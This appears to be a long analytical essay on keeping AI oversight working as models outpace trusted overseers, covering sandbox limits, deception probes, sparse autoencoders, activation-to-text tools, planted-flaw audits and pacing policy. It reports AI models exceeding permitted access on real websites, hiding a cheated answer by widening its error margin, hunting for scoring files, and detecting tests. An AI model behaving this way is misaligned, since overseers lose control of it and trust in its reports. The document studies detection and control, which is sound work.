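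In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases in which Claude had overstepped its limits on real websites, with minimal impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

These measures were disruptive but tolerable. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lab that stopped all progress for a month would forgo about 1.2 points, and Anthropic's April freeze stopped much less than that. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases or paused some training, but neither is stopping.

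The restrictions may also weaken the evidence that labs use to decide which models to trust. The UK's AI Security Institute stopped allowing internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests after Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Offline tests are safer, but they show less about how a model behaves online. They may also look more artificial to recent models, which seem to be good at recognising tests.

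Badly designed limits can encourage a model to exceed them. Anthropic found that agents often look for another way to finish a task when the intended way is impossible, so it asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution. It also asks them to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access. If a model is wrongly told it has no access, it may conclude that the real systems it reaches are part of a simulation.

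### Why AI research is hard to restrict

An AI that does AI research needs access to code, data, computing power and often other models. A lab could make it request each of these separately, but people would have to review the requests. If every agent makes four requests a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, one person working eight hours can handle only eight agents. Automatic approval would save time, but the system approving requests would have to judge what the agent was planning, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary. A guardrail such as Scientist AI would face the same difficulty.

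Anthropic now routes customers' requests about developing frontier models from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. But if its own researchers had to use an older model instead of Model 2, they would lose much of the speed they wanted from AI.

Limits on access also do not stop people from using bad research, such as flawed training environments. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to take harmful actions to get high scores. If a lab trained its next model on environments like these, the AI that designed them could therefore damage that model without leaving its sandbox, the isolated system it works in.

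Even Anthropic's own staff had difficulty checking the environments. Automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed ones, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the monitors missed other flaws. Nobody knows how to write "this environment rewards only honest work" as a property that a proof checker could verify. The same is true of most claims about whether a model is safe.

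Proofs might be more useful for the limits themselves. A lab could ask its strongest model to prove that the software around a sandbox lets programs send data out only through one approved channel. Overseers would have to understand that property, but not the proof. The lab could then let the model run experiments freely inside the sandbox. People would still have to read whatever came out through the channel and decide whether to believe it.

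## Can interpretability show that the strong model itself can be trusted?

A lab that restricts its strongest model still has to decide whether to believe what the model writes. Interpretability methods examine a model's internal computation and not only its outputs. If developers could use them to establish that the strongest model was not scheming, it would count as trusted. The capability gap would then be zero, and no weaker model would have to judge a stronger one.

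Interpreting a model's internals may also take less ability than judging its work. A reviewer has to understand the research to find a false claim in a paper, whereas a tool only has to recognise what belief looks like inside the model to tell whether the model believes the claim. But such a tool cannot catch a mistake that the model believes, so a model could pass every check and still produce the "slop" that Wentworth fears.

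### Probes

At every layer of its network, a language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. To build a linear probe for lying, researchers run the model on honest and dishonest answers, record the activations h, and fit a set of weights w and a constant b:

P(dishonest) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

They then choose a threshold that few honest answers exceed, and apply the probe to new text.

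Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained linear and more elaborate probes on 152,980 conversations. About half ended with a false statement, usually one that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They trained separate probes for nine models with public weights, then tested the probes on agents instructed to complete a secret side task. After each of an agent's actions, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

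The best probes ranked a harmful action above a harmless one 98.7% of the time in one set of tasks and 98.0% in another. The strongest monitoring models that read only the agents' actions did so 97.7% and 97.6% of the time. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, and cost far less to run. But the monitors were not given the agents' written reasoning, so a lab that can still read its model's reasoning might gain less from a probe.

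The method still worked on larger models, but model size affected which probes worked well. Every kind of probe did worst on the smallest model in each family. On Kimi K3, one of the largest, linear probes scored 89%, while two kinds that combined information from many layers and words scored 98%. Each model needs its own probe, so a lab can't assume that the design it used for its last model will work as well on the next.

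Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a busy lab. If one action in 10,000 is sabotage and a probe catches 90% of it, the probe will raise about 110 false alarms for every real detection.

Hidden goals are a harder test, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained to pursue a secret goal and deny having it. The probes separated lies from honest denials with scores between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two more, and only 63% for one that deliberately underperformed at maths. Cooney and colleagues (2026), who built seven of the eight models, had earlier found probes ineffective on this task. On average, though, the probes worked only about as well as asking each model about its goal and comparing the probabilities it gave to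 an admission and a denial.

One model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When its instructions said the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal, with false alarms on 2% of honest denials. When the instructions said the user was on the free tier, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the user is on the free tier. A schemer whose aims become active only in certain situations could therefore pass the probe in all others.

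Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose linear probe improved detection scores by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved them by 0.108. A lab that doesn't know how its model might deceive it can't make that choice in advance. The newer results suggest that more varied training data can partly make up for this, but the probes still target only false statements, and a model could mislead people without making any.

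### Feature dictionaries

Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for before they build it. A feature dictionary gives them a large set of possible concepts to search. They train a network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each list of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts in which it is strongest.

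Anthropic used such a dictionary to monitor the training of Mythos Preview, which was its first use of the method at this scale. It picked out features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating, and periodically sampled training records. It flagged a record if one of these features was more active in it than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude grouped the flagged records and discarded those with innocent explanations, such as a story about a liar. People then read the most worrying groups. In one record, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active as the model searched for the files that determined its score.

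This process still relied on a model to decide what people would see, and nobody knew how many bad records it had failed to flag. Anthropic says it never used the features directly as a training signal. This matters because a model trained that way might learn to misbehave without activating them.

A feature's name can also be misleading. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a model that was searching for passwords it should not have had, the model often stopped and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered the risky approach. So a strong "unsafe" signal might mean that a model is about to do something dangerous or about to refuse.

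### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an Anthropic tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. It works like this:

1. Take the activations from one point in a text.
2. Have a copy of the model write a short description of them.
3. Have another copy reconstruct the activations from the description alone.
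4. Reward both copies for making the reconstruction accurate.

The researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

The tested tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The tool for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the tools for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the tools' descriptions contained useful information.

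Its main use so far has been to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of records from a test of destructive coding, although Opus 4.6 never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed, but they moved in the expected direction when the researchers made tests more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven rewritten tests.

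The tool also misses things. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the tool found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because the researchers read only 50 fragments of each record. It also produces false claims, such as naming a source that a text about Korean historical records never mentioned. False claims remained common throughout training, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

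An untrusted model poses a further difficulty because both halves of the tool start as copies of it and could in theory develop a private code. The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code. These results are weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete, since 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations remains unexplained.

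### Audits for a planted flaw

Auditing exercises test whether these methods can find a problem that nobody has described to the auditor. In the best-known one, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. In 2025, three of four human teams worked out the model's hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

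Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the auditor had to discover that the model knew its habits exploited scoring errors. According to Anthropic, it won 12% to 15% of the time with the text tool and under 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. The auditor had no access to the model's training data in either case. Feature dictionaries did not reliably help. They revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that linked them.

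An auditor that succeeds 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But in a real audit, nobody would already know the answer, so the lab would have to work out which of the ten reports was right. The exercise was also easier because earlier research had shown which layer of the model to read. When the researchers read a later layer instead, the text tool's output mentioned the habits but not the motive.

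### How much Anthropic relied on these methods

Anthropic used interpretability in several of its 2026 safety assessments, but mostly as supporting evidence.

| Assessment | What interpretability contributed | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, February | "Exploratory" investigations of Opus 4.6 | One of seven supports for one of four main claims |
| Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, April | Training monitoring, case studies and measures of test awareness | One part of a broad alignment assessment |
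| Anthropic's Alignment Risk Update, April | A "limited amount" of work on recent models | Further reassurance |
| Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, June | Signs that the model was aware its reckless actions broke rules | Helped to explain misbehaviour that tests had already found |

Interpretability was most useful for testing whether Mythos Preview behaved well only because it recognised tests. In audits, the text tool and a check of the model's written responses found that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without saying so, and found unclear signs in another 9.4%. In ordinary coding sessions, the text tool found this awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. Anthropic then suppressed the internal signals for being tested in an early version of the model and repeated the audits. Misbehaviour rose modestly, mainly because the model helped more with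 misuse. No record scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

This makes it less likely that the audits were badly misleading, as long as the suppression worked. Mowshowitz also thinks the text tool's readings provide some reassurance about Anthropic's covert-capabilities claim. But Anthropic would probably have reached the same overall verdicts without interpretability. For example, it raised its risk estimate in August because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

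### Too few real cases

To measure how often a tool misses deception, researchers need known examples of deception, and they have very few from ordinary training. When Claude hacked real websites during evaluations, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. Anthropic also examined two cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened its margin of error so the result would not look suspicious. Internal features associated with avoiding suspicion were active at the time, but the model had also written down what it was doing, so a person could have caught it without interpretability tools.

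Even if a tool catches two out of two real cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 78%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

Researchers therefore plant flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Training a model to hide a goal might leave clear traces that gradual changes over a long training run would not. The model that underperformed at maths shows how a planted flaw can be harder to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it often did not believe it had the goal they had tried to give it, in which case there was no lie for the probe to find. The probe's score rose from 63% to 93% when the model was given an example of the behaviour.

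Censorship offers a more natural test, because some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects without researchers having trained them to do so for an experiment. On answers that another model judged clearly true or clearly false, the probes scored at least 98% for every model but the smallest. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to a model that is hiding a plan, which is very different from repeating an official position.

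Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes all this evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested. If a model recognises nearly every test, researchers will have few examples of its activations when it thinks its actions have real consequences.

### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubts

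Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers were close to a breakthrough. He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that the tools leave too much of a model unexplained to prove that it isn't deceptive, and that more capable models may be even harder to understand. Studying behaviour also has serious weaknesses, so he did not expect either approach to provide high confidence. He still wanted labs to use interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it can catch some things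 that other methods miss.

Interpretability tools have improved since then. In earlier versions of the Haiku audit, they worked only when researchers had built them using the data that created the flaw. By May 2026, the text tool could sometimes find the motive without that data, and Anthropic was using it on its strongest models. By October, probes were competitive with monitors that cost much more to run.

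But winning 15% of the time against a small model with a planted flaw is far from reliable detection. Even on a generous reading, researchers have only until the end of 2027 to meet Amodei's goal. AI agents may speed up the research, as they have other safety experiments, but people would then have to check tools that an untrusted model helped design. So far the evidence fits Nanda's position better. Researchers have used the tools successfully to raise suspicions and explain known misbehaviour, but nobody has shown that the tools can establish that a model is trustworthy.

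### What it costs

Probes take little compute, and researchers can reuse most of the probes' training conversations on new models. The text tool takes much more. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the tool's main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours. The tool then generates about 500 fragments of text for each fragment it reads, so reading a full 10,000-fragment record would produce 5 million fragments. Sampling 50 points cuts this to 25,000 but leaves most of the record unread.

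Very large models also need special software. The company Goodfire modified a system for running AI models to apply core interpretability methods to the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking in a single overnight run. Specialist staff may be harder to find than chips. The paper on the text tool has 20 authors, who also relied on Anthropic's infrastructure teams.

Outsiders face a bigger obstacle because they often lack the access to a model's internals that they need. Hollinsworth and colleagues could study only models with public weights, so their results do not show how well probes work on Claude or GPT. A regulator checking a lab's claim would need the lab to run the tools or give it secure access.

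How long a lab delays deployment depends on how much it wants to know about the model first. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time held a model back for a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company. It published fuller interpretability results six weeks after internal use began, and many of them concerned earlier versions of the model. A lab that waited six weeks for such results would give up about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the usual rate of progress.

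### What result would be enough?

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its strongest model is scheming, and wants to reduce this to 0.1% before it calls the model trusted. If honest models always pass the lab's tests, the tests must miss no more than about 0.9% of schemers. To show this with 95% confidence, the lab would have to run the tests on about 330 representative schemers and catch every one, and no lab has nearly that many.

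Combining methods would help if they failed independently. Three methods that each miss 20% of schemers would together miss 0.8%, and a lab could show that each method was this good by testing it on 14 schemers and finding that it caught them all. But probes, feature dictionaries and text tools all read the same activations, so a schemer that one of them misses may well escape the others. Evidence from the model's training data and its behavior in real use would be more independent.

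The most convincing evidence would probably come from a blind audit of models as capable as the one the lab wants to trust. Separate teams would plant many kinds of flaw, including some that appear only in rare situations, and mix the altered models with clean ones. This would be difficult without a trusted model to use as the clean version. Auditors would have to fix their methods in advance and catch nearly every flaw, with few false positives and without seeing the data that caused the flaws. The same methods would also have to catch any deception in the lab's own records that arose without being planted. The strong model would then have to pass the audit both normally and with its internal signals that it is being tested suppressed.

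Lee's scoped trust would require less. A lab that wanted the model only to review research code could plant only flaws that involve sabotaging a review. It could also run the probes throughout the model's work instead of relying on one examination beforehand. The lab would still have to repeat the audit after any training that might have changed the model's aims or made the probes outdated.

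## Where should a lab put its effort under different forecasts of the gap?

A lab has four ways to keep its oversight working as its models improve, and each acts on a different part of the earlier estimate of how long it has:

time left = (tolerable gap − present gap) ÷ (frontier growth − trusted growth)

Distillation and specialised training make trusted models better at checking, so trusted capability grows faster. Limits on what the strong model may do widen the gap the lab can tolerate, because the overseer has less to judge. Interpretability could let the lab trust stronger models, which would shrink the present gap. The lab can also slow development so that frontier capability grows more slowly.

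Which of these helps most depends on how fast the gap is growing. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before: a tolerable gap of 15 index points, a current gap of 5, and yearly growth of 14 points for frontier models and 7 for trusted models.

| Situation | Time left with no improvement | If trusted models gain 3 more points a year | If the plan tolerates 5 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
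| Growth stays steady | 17 months | 30 months | 26 months |
| Frontier growth doubles | 5.7 months | 6.7 months | 8.6 months |
| Frontier suddenly jumps 8 points | 3.4 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Better training helps most when the frontier grows steadily, because its gains build up over time. If the frontier speeds up or jumps, the lab runs out of time before those gains build up, and tolerating a larger gap helps more. Learning to trust a model 5 points stronger has the same effect as tolerating a gap 5 points larger. Nobody knows what resources either improvement would take, so we can't tell from these numbers which is the better use of them.

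### What the four routes cost

The times in this table are rough guesses. The costs come mostly from what labs and researchers have reported.

| Route | Money and compute | Lost usefulness | Time until it works | What it assumes | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Low for a small overseer; close to the cost of retraining for the most durable removal of an ability | None in the strong model; some general ability in the overseer | Weeks for a small overseer; unknown for removing the ability to scheme | The student learns its teacher's skills without its faults | Perhaps not at all, since a student with its teacher's faults can pass ordinary safety tests |
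| Specialised training | Under 1% extra compute for the cheapest classifiers; $15 to $25 for a thorough code review | False alarms and a few refused requests | Weeks to months | Checking improves faster than scheming, and carries over to new faults | Low scores on kinds of fault the lab kept out of training |
| Limited affordances | Little compute, but a lot of engineers' time | Small for narrow jobs, large for AI research | Days to change a setting; months to check them all | Harm has to pass through something the lab controls | Unexpected connections in the logs, if anyone looks |
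| Interpretability | Very little for a probe; hundreds of chip-hours or more for tools that describe activations, plus scarce specialists | None while it runs, but possibly a delay before release | Already useful as an alarm; unknown as proof that a model is trustworthy | Planted flaws resemble natural ones | Planted flaws that a blind audit misses; a real schemer might never show |

Staff may be harder to find than money, because the people best able to build a good overseer are often the ones who would otherwise be building the next model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have switched from building more capable models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others are following, including several of the company's most senior capabilities leads.

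The last column probably deserves more weight than the first. A failed network limit at least leaves a record, but when a distilled overseer learns reckless behavior from its teacher model, the lab may see nothing unusual. A lab that can't pursue all four routes should start with those whose failures it can detect, and should be wary of dropping a limit because an interpretability tool found no problem.

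### How the safety tax changes

All of these costs are part of the safety tax, which for a single task is

safety tax = (cost with safeguards ÷ cost without them) − 1

Suppose a coding task costs $5 to run and $0.25 to check with a trusted model. The trusted model refers 2% of tasks to an engineer, who spends an hour on each at $120, or an average of $2.40 per task. Together, the check and the engineer's time add $2.65 per task, a tax of 53%. If a stronger model then writes code that the trusted model often can't follow, and the trusted model refers 10% of tasks, the tax rises to 245%. The whole increase pays for engineers' time.

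The tax is close to zero for models too weak to do much damage. It should still be fairly low for the first models about as capable as people, because they would struggle to gain power of their own while a lab controls the computers they run on. It probably peaks when models are somewhat more capable than the best human experts, since they could then do enormous harm and developers would have little experience of making such models safe. It might fall again for much stronger systems, if people and AIs have worked out by then how to build minds that need little supervision. This later fall is the most speculative part of the forecast, because it assumes that humanity gets past the peak and that what worked on one kind of AI works on the next.

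AI can raise the peak by speeding up capabilities research more than safety research. This could happen because capabilities research often has a score to improve, which safety research often lacks. Suppose a lab gives 20% of its research effort to safety. If AI makes its capabilities research 1.9 times as fast and its safety research 1.3 times as fast, the lab has to raise that share to 27% to keep progress in the two in proportion. If capabilities research became three times as fast and safety research no faster, the share would have to be 43%.

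How much a lab can slow its progress for safety depends on its rivals. A lab three months ahead has a lead of about 3.5 index points. If its safeguards slow its progress by 10%, it gains 1.4 fewer points a year, and its lead over a rival with no safeguards would last two and a half years. Safeguards that slow it by 30% would use up the lead in ten months. A lab in this position has to save the safeguards that slow it most for when they matter most, or find a way to make its rivals accept a slowdown too.

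### A small, steady gap

If trusted models keep pace with the frontier, the formula gives no deadline. The most likely reason would be that even the strongest models are still too weak to hide a plan, so the lab trusts them all. The lab should therefore put its effort first into testing whether that is true, with stealth tests hard enough to set an upper limit on what a model can do. It should then train overseers to catch honest mistakes, because poor research would be a bigger danger than sabotage. Under this forecast, making the lab's own researchers use an older model would be wasteful and would quickly benefit competitors.

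The lab should stop treating a new model as safe because the last one was. If it trusts its models only because they are too weak to be dangerous, a single release can end that trust. The gap between its most capable trusted and untrusted models then jumps from zero to the difference in capability between the new model and the last one that was clearly too weak. If that earlier model is nine months old, the gap is about 10.5 points.

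Google DeepMind's five stealth tests could help a lab decide when to change strategy. A lab would be wise to do so when a model passes three, one short of DeepMind's limit, because test results arrive late and can understate a model's abilities.

### A gap that widens steadily

Under this forecast, specialised training comes first because there is time for it to produce results. Competition also threatens it least, because a lab can publish its methods for training overseers without giving away much of its lead, and rivals that adopt them become safer too. The lab should keep the test faults private, though, or the next model may learn about them from its training data. Interpretability work has to start at the same time, because specialised training will eventually make the overseer so capable that the lab can no longer trust it on the grounds that it is weak.

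Under this forecast, a lab can't go on relying on the same old model as its only overseer. It also has to act before the gap reaches the limit, because both measuring and responding take time:

trigger gap = tolerable gap − yearly growth of the gap × years needed to measure and respond

Suppose measuring the gap takes four months, roughly the delay before METR published its review of Anthropic's July models, and training and installing a better overseer takes another six. If the gap grows by 7 points a year, the lab should act when the gap reaches about 9.2 points. A lab that trusts only models from nine months ago has probably passed that point already. If the gap grows by 21 points a year, the threshold for acting is below zero, so the lab would have to start before there was any gap.

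The gap may already be growing by more than 7 points a year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the 1.9 falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. If frontier growth is 1.4 times the usual 14 points and trusted models still gain 7, the 17 months shrink to about 9.5. At 1.9 times, they shrink to about 6. Both times are slightly too short, because the 14 points already include some of the acceleration.

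The index can't measure how well an overseer performs, so the lab should also plant faults in the newest model's real work and record how many the overseer catches. With a hundred planted faults, the lab could estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious decline from one model to the next.

### A sudden jump

A jump in capability could leave no time to train a better overseer, so the lab should set limits in advance. Every new model would start with no live internet access, narrow credentials and short tasks, and would get more freedom only as tests justified it. Anthropic has already done something like this by delaying one frontier model's full internal deployment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

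Trend lines and overseers tuned to the previous model's mistakes are of little use if capabilities jump. Such a jump seems more likely than it did a year ago. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The lab should test the model several times during training and tighten its limits if any important skill is more than about 5 points, or four months of ordinary progress, ahead of the trend. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A cautious lab would therefore treat a test that has become too easy as if it had revealed a jump in capability.

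An 8-point jump would put a lab about seven months ahead of where it expected to be, so it could wait before using the new model, although the model would be very profitable to use. If a rival makes the jump instead, the lab won't have that lead and will feel pressure to loosen its own limits. The best time for labs to promise restraint is therefore before anyone knows which of them will jump first.

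### No agreement on which models are trusted

This is closest to the situation at the end of 2026. The three candidates for a lab's strongest trusted model range from the newest model to one about 20 months older. At the usual rate of progress, they imply gaps of 0, 10.5 and 23 points. If a plan tolerates a gap of 15 points, the first would let the lab carry on, the second would mean it had to hurry, and the third would mean the plan had already failed.

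The lab should first put effort into gathering evidence that could settle the argument, such as blind audits with outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting evaluators who have the same sort of access as employees. Until the lab has better evidence, it should favour safeguards that work whichever adviser is right, mainly limits and machine-checked proofs.

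A lab should stop treating an all-clear from a single overseer as sufficient. Running monitors from different developers on the same records would help, because a serious disagreement between them means that at least one is wrong. The lab should investigate if such disagreements become more common after a new release. It should also withdraw trust from any model that, in a blind audit, misses flaws that models of similar ability usually catch.

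Competition makes this disagreement harder to resolve. If two labs have similar models and one calls its model trusted, that lab has lower safety costs. Labs therefore have a financial reason to define "trusted" loosely, which is a good reason to have someone outside the lab apply the definition.

### What to do whatever the forecast

Some precautions take so little effort, or are so useful, that they are worth taking under almost any forecast. These include blocking outgoing internet traffic by default and keeping older models available as monitors, since they might turn out to be the lab's last trusted ones. Labs should also record which models were trained on the outputs of which others, because a fault in one model can pass to another through training data that looks clean.

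Planted faults are worth the trouble under every forecast too. They show whether an overseer is missing things, whatever the reason.

Finally, a lab should write down its triggers in advance and say who has the authority to act on them. In August Anthropic denied that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, but Constantin reports that by November it accepted that it had. If the gap can pass its limit within six months, three months is a long time to spend settling that question.

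### Slowing the frontier

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the levels of capability that a developer can handle safely its safety range. A developer can widen the range, get better at judging where it ends, or hold its models back so that they stay inside it. For a plan that depends on a trusted overseer, the range ends at roughly

highest safe capability = ability of the strongest trusted model + tolerable gap

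The four routes raise this limit, and slowing down gives them more time to do so. The range will be narrower in practice than in theory, because companies have deadlines and sometimes misconfigure their test environments.

Carlsmith expects restraint to be hard to sustain, so its timing matters. One option is to use it when AIs are capable enough to transform safety research but, given the limits on them, still can't overpower humanity. A month's delay in that period allows much more safety research than a month's delay earlier. Amodei argues similarly in his September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

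The period might be very short, or might not exist, if models become dangerous before they become useful enough. Labs may not be able to trust the models that can do excellent safety research. There is also a case for slowing down earlier. Carlsmith acknowledges that practicing restraint could make it easier later, and that people have good reason to doubt anyone who develops AI as fast as possible and promises to stop just before it becomes too dangerous.

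In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a commentary on the letter, reports 1,224 signatories and points out that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The request is modest, and sensible when forecasts disagree so much, because the option to slow down is valuable even if nobody uses it.

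Others have since gone further. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. He still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and let the government block training or releases (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

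### What would a wait of 60 to 90 days gain?

At 14 index points a year, the frontier normally gains 2.3 to 3.5 points during a wait of two or three months. If frontier progress stopped for the wait and trusted models kept improving by 7 points a year, the capability gap would shrink by 1.2 to 1.7 points. If trusted models did not improve either, the gap would not change, and the lab would reach its limit two or three months later without a better overseer.

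Even 2.3 to 3.5 points is probably too high an estimate of the effect, because the lab could presumably go on doing research with its previous model. What it loses is the extra speed that the new one would have provided:

days of progress lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

If the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the old one did, a lab that waits 90 days loses 18 days of progress, or about 0.7 points. If the new model makes research twice as fast, the lab loses 45 days, or 1.7 points. So the wait slows progress only a little in ordinary times, and more when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when a lab most needs to slow down.

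Anthropic itself has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. With a speed-up of 1.25, it loses less than three days of progress by waiting. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. The Straits Times attributes the difference between 14 days and his own recommendation to pressure on labs to satisfy investors.

A wait could still be worthwhile if the lab used it well. The fuller interpretability results on Mythos Preview took six weeks, so similar work might fit into 60 days but not 14. A lab could also use the time to tighten its limits, which would raise the tolerable gap. Anthropic separately delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

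If a lab waits before using a new model for research on making future models more capable, the model might still be able to help with safety research from the first day. This could keep safety research from falling behind, but it could also let an untrusted model sabotage the work meant to control it. A lab should therefore start the model on experiments that have clear scores and keep it away from the design of its own overseers.

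### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a way for big companies to use regulation to keep out smaller ones. Sacks argues that the plan's costs are fixed, so a large lab with one family of models can afford them but makers of many small custom models can't. If assessing a model cost $20 million, a lab earning $20 billion from one model would spend 0.1% of its revenue. A firm earning $50 million from ten custom models would owe $200 million, four times its revenue.

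This objection would be strong against a law that covered every model, but it is much weaker against one that covers only new frontier models, which is how Constantin describes the risk assessments Amodei wants. Deciding which models to cover will still be hard. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

Whether a legally required wait would protect the leading lab depends on how the law is worded. If every lab had to wait equally long after every model, their order would stay much the same. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law worded that way would make the leader wait while other labs caught up, so it would probably not help the leader capture the market.

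As an alternative, Sacks said in September that labs were free to slow down by themselves and that product liability should discipline AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. Liability is particularly poorly suited to a capability gap, because nobody can sue over sabotage that nobody has noticed, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

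Amodei also has critics who want more regulation. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the rules is winning.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is close to a cap on the capability gap, with people as the trusted overseers. But people improve very slowly, so a fixed cap relative to unaided people would soon stop progress. OpenAI wants the limits to evolve, and to require proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the thresholds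 turn out to be specific, but the limits can't be enforced without numbers.

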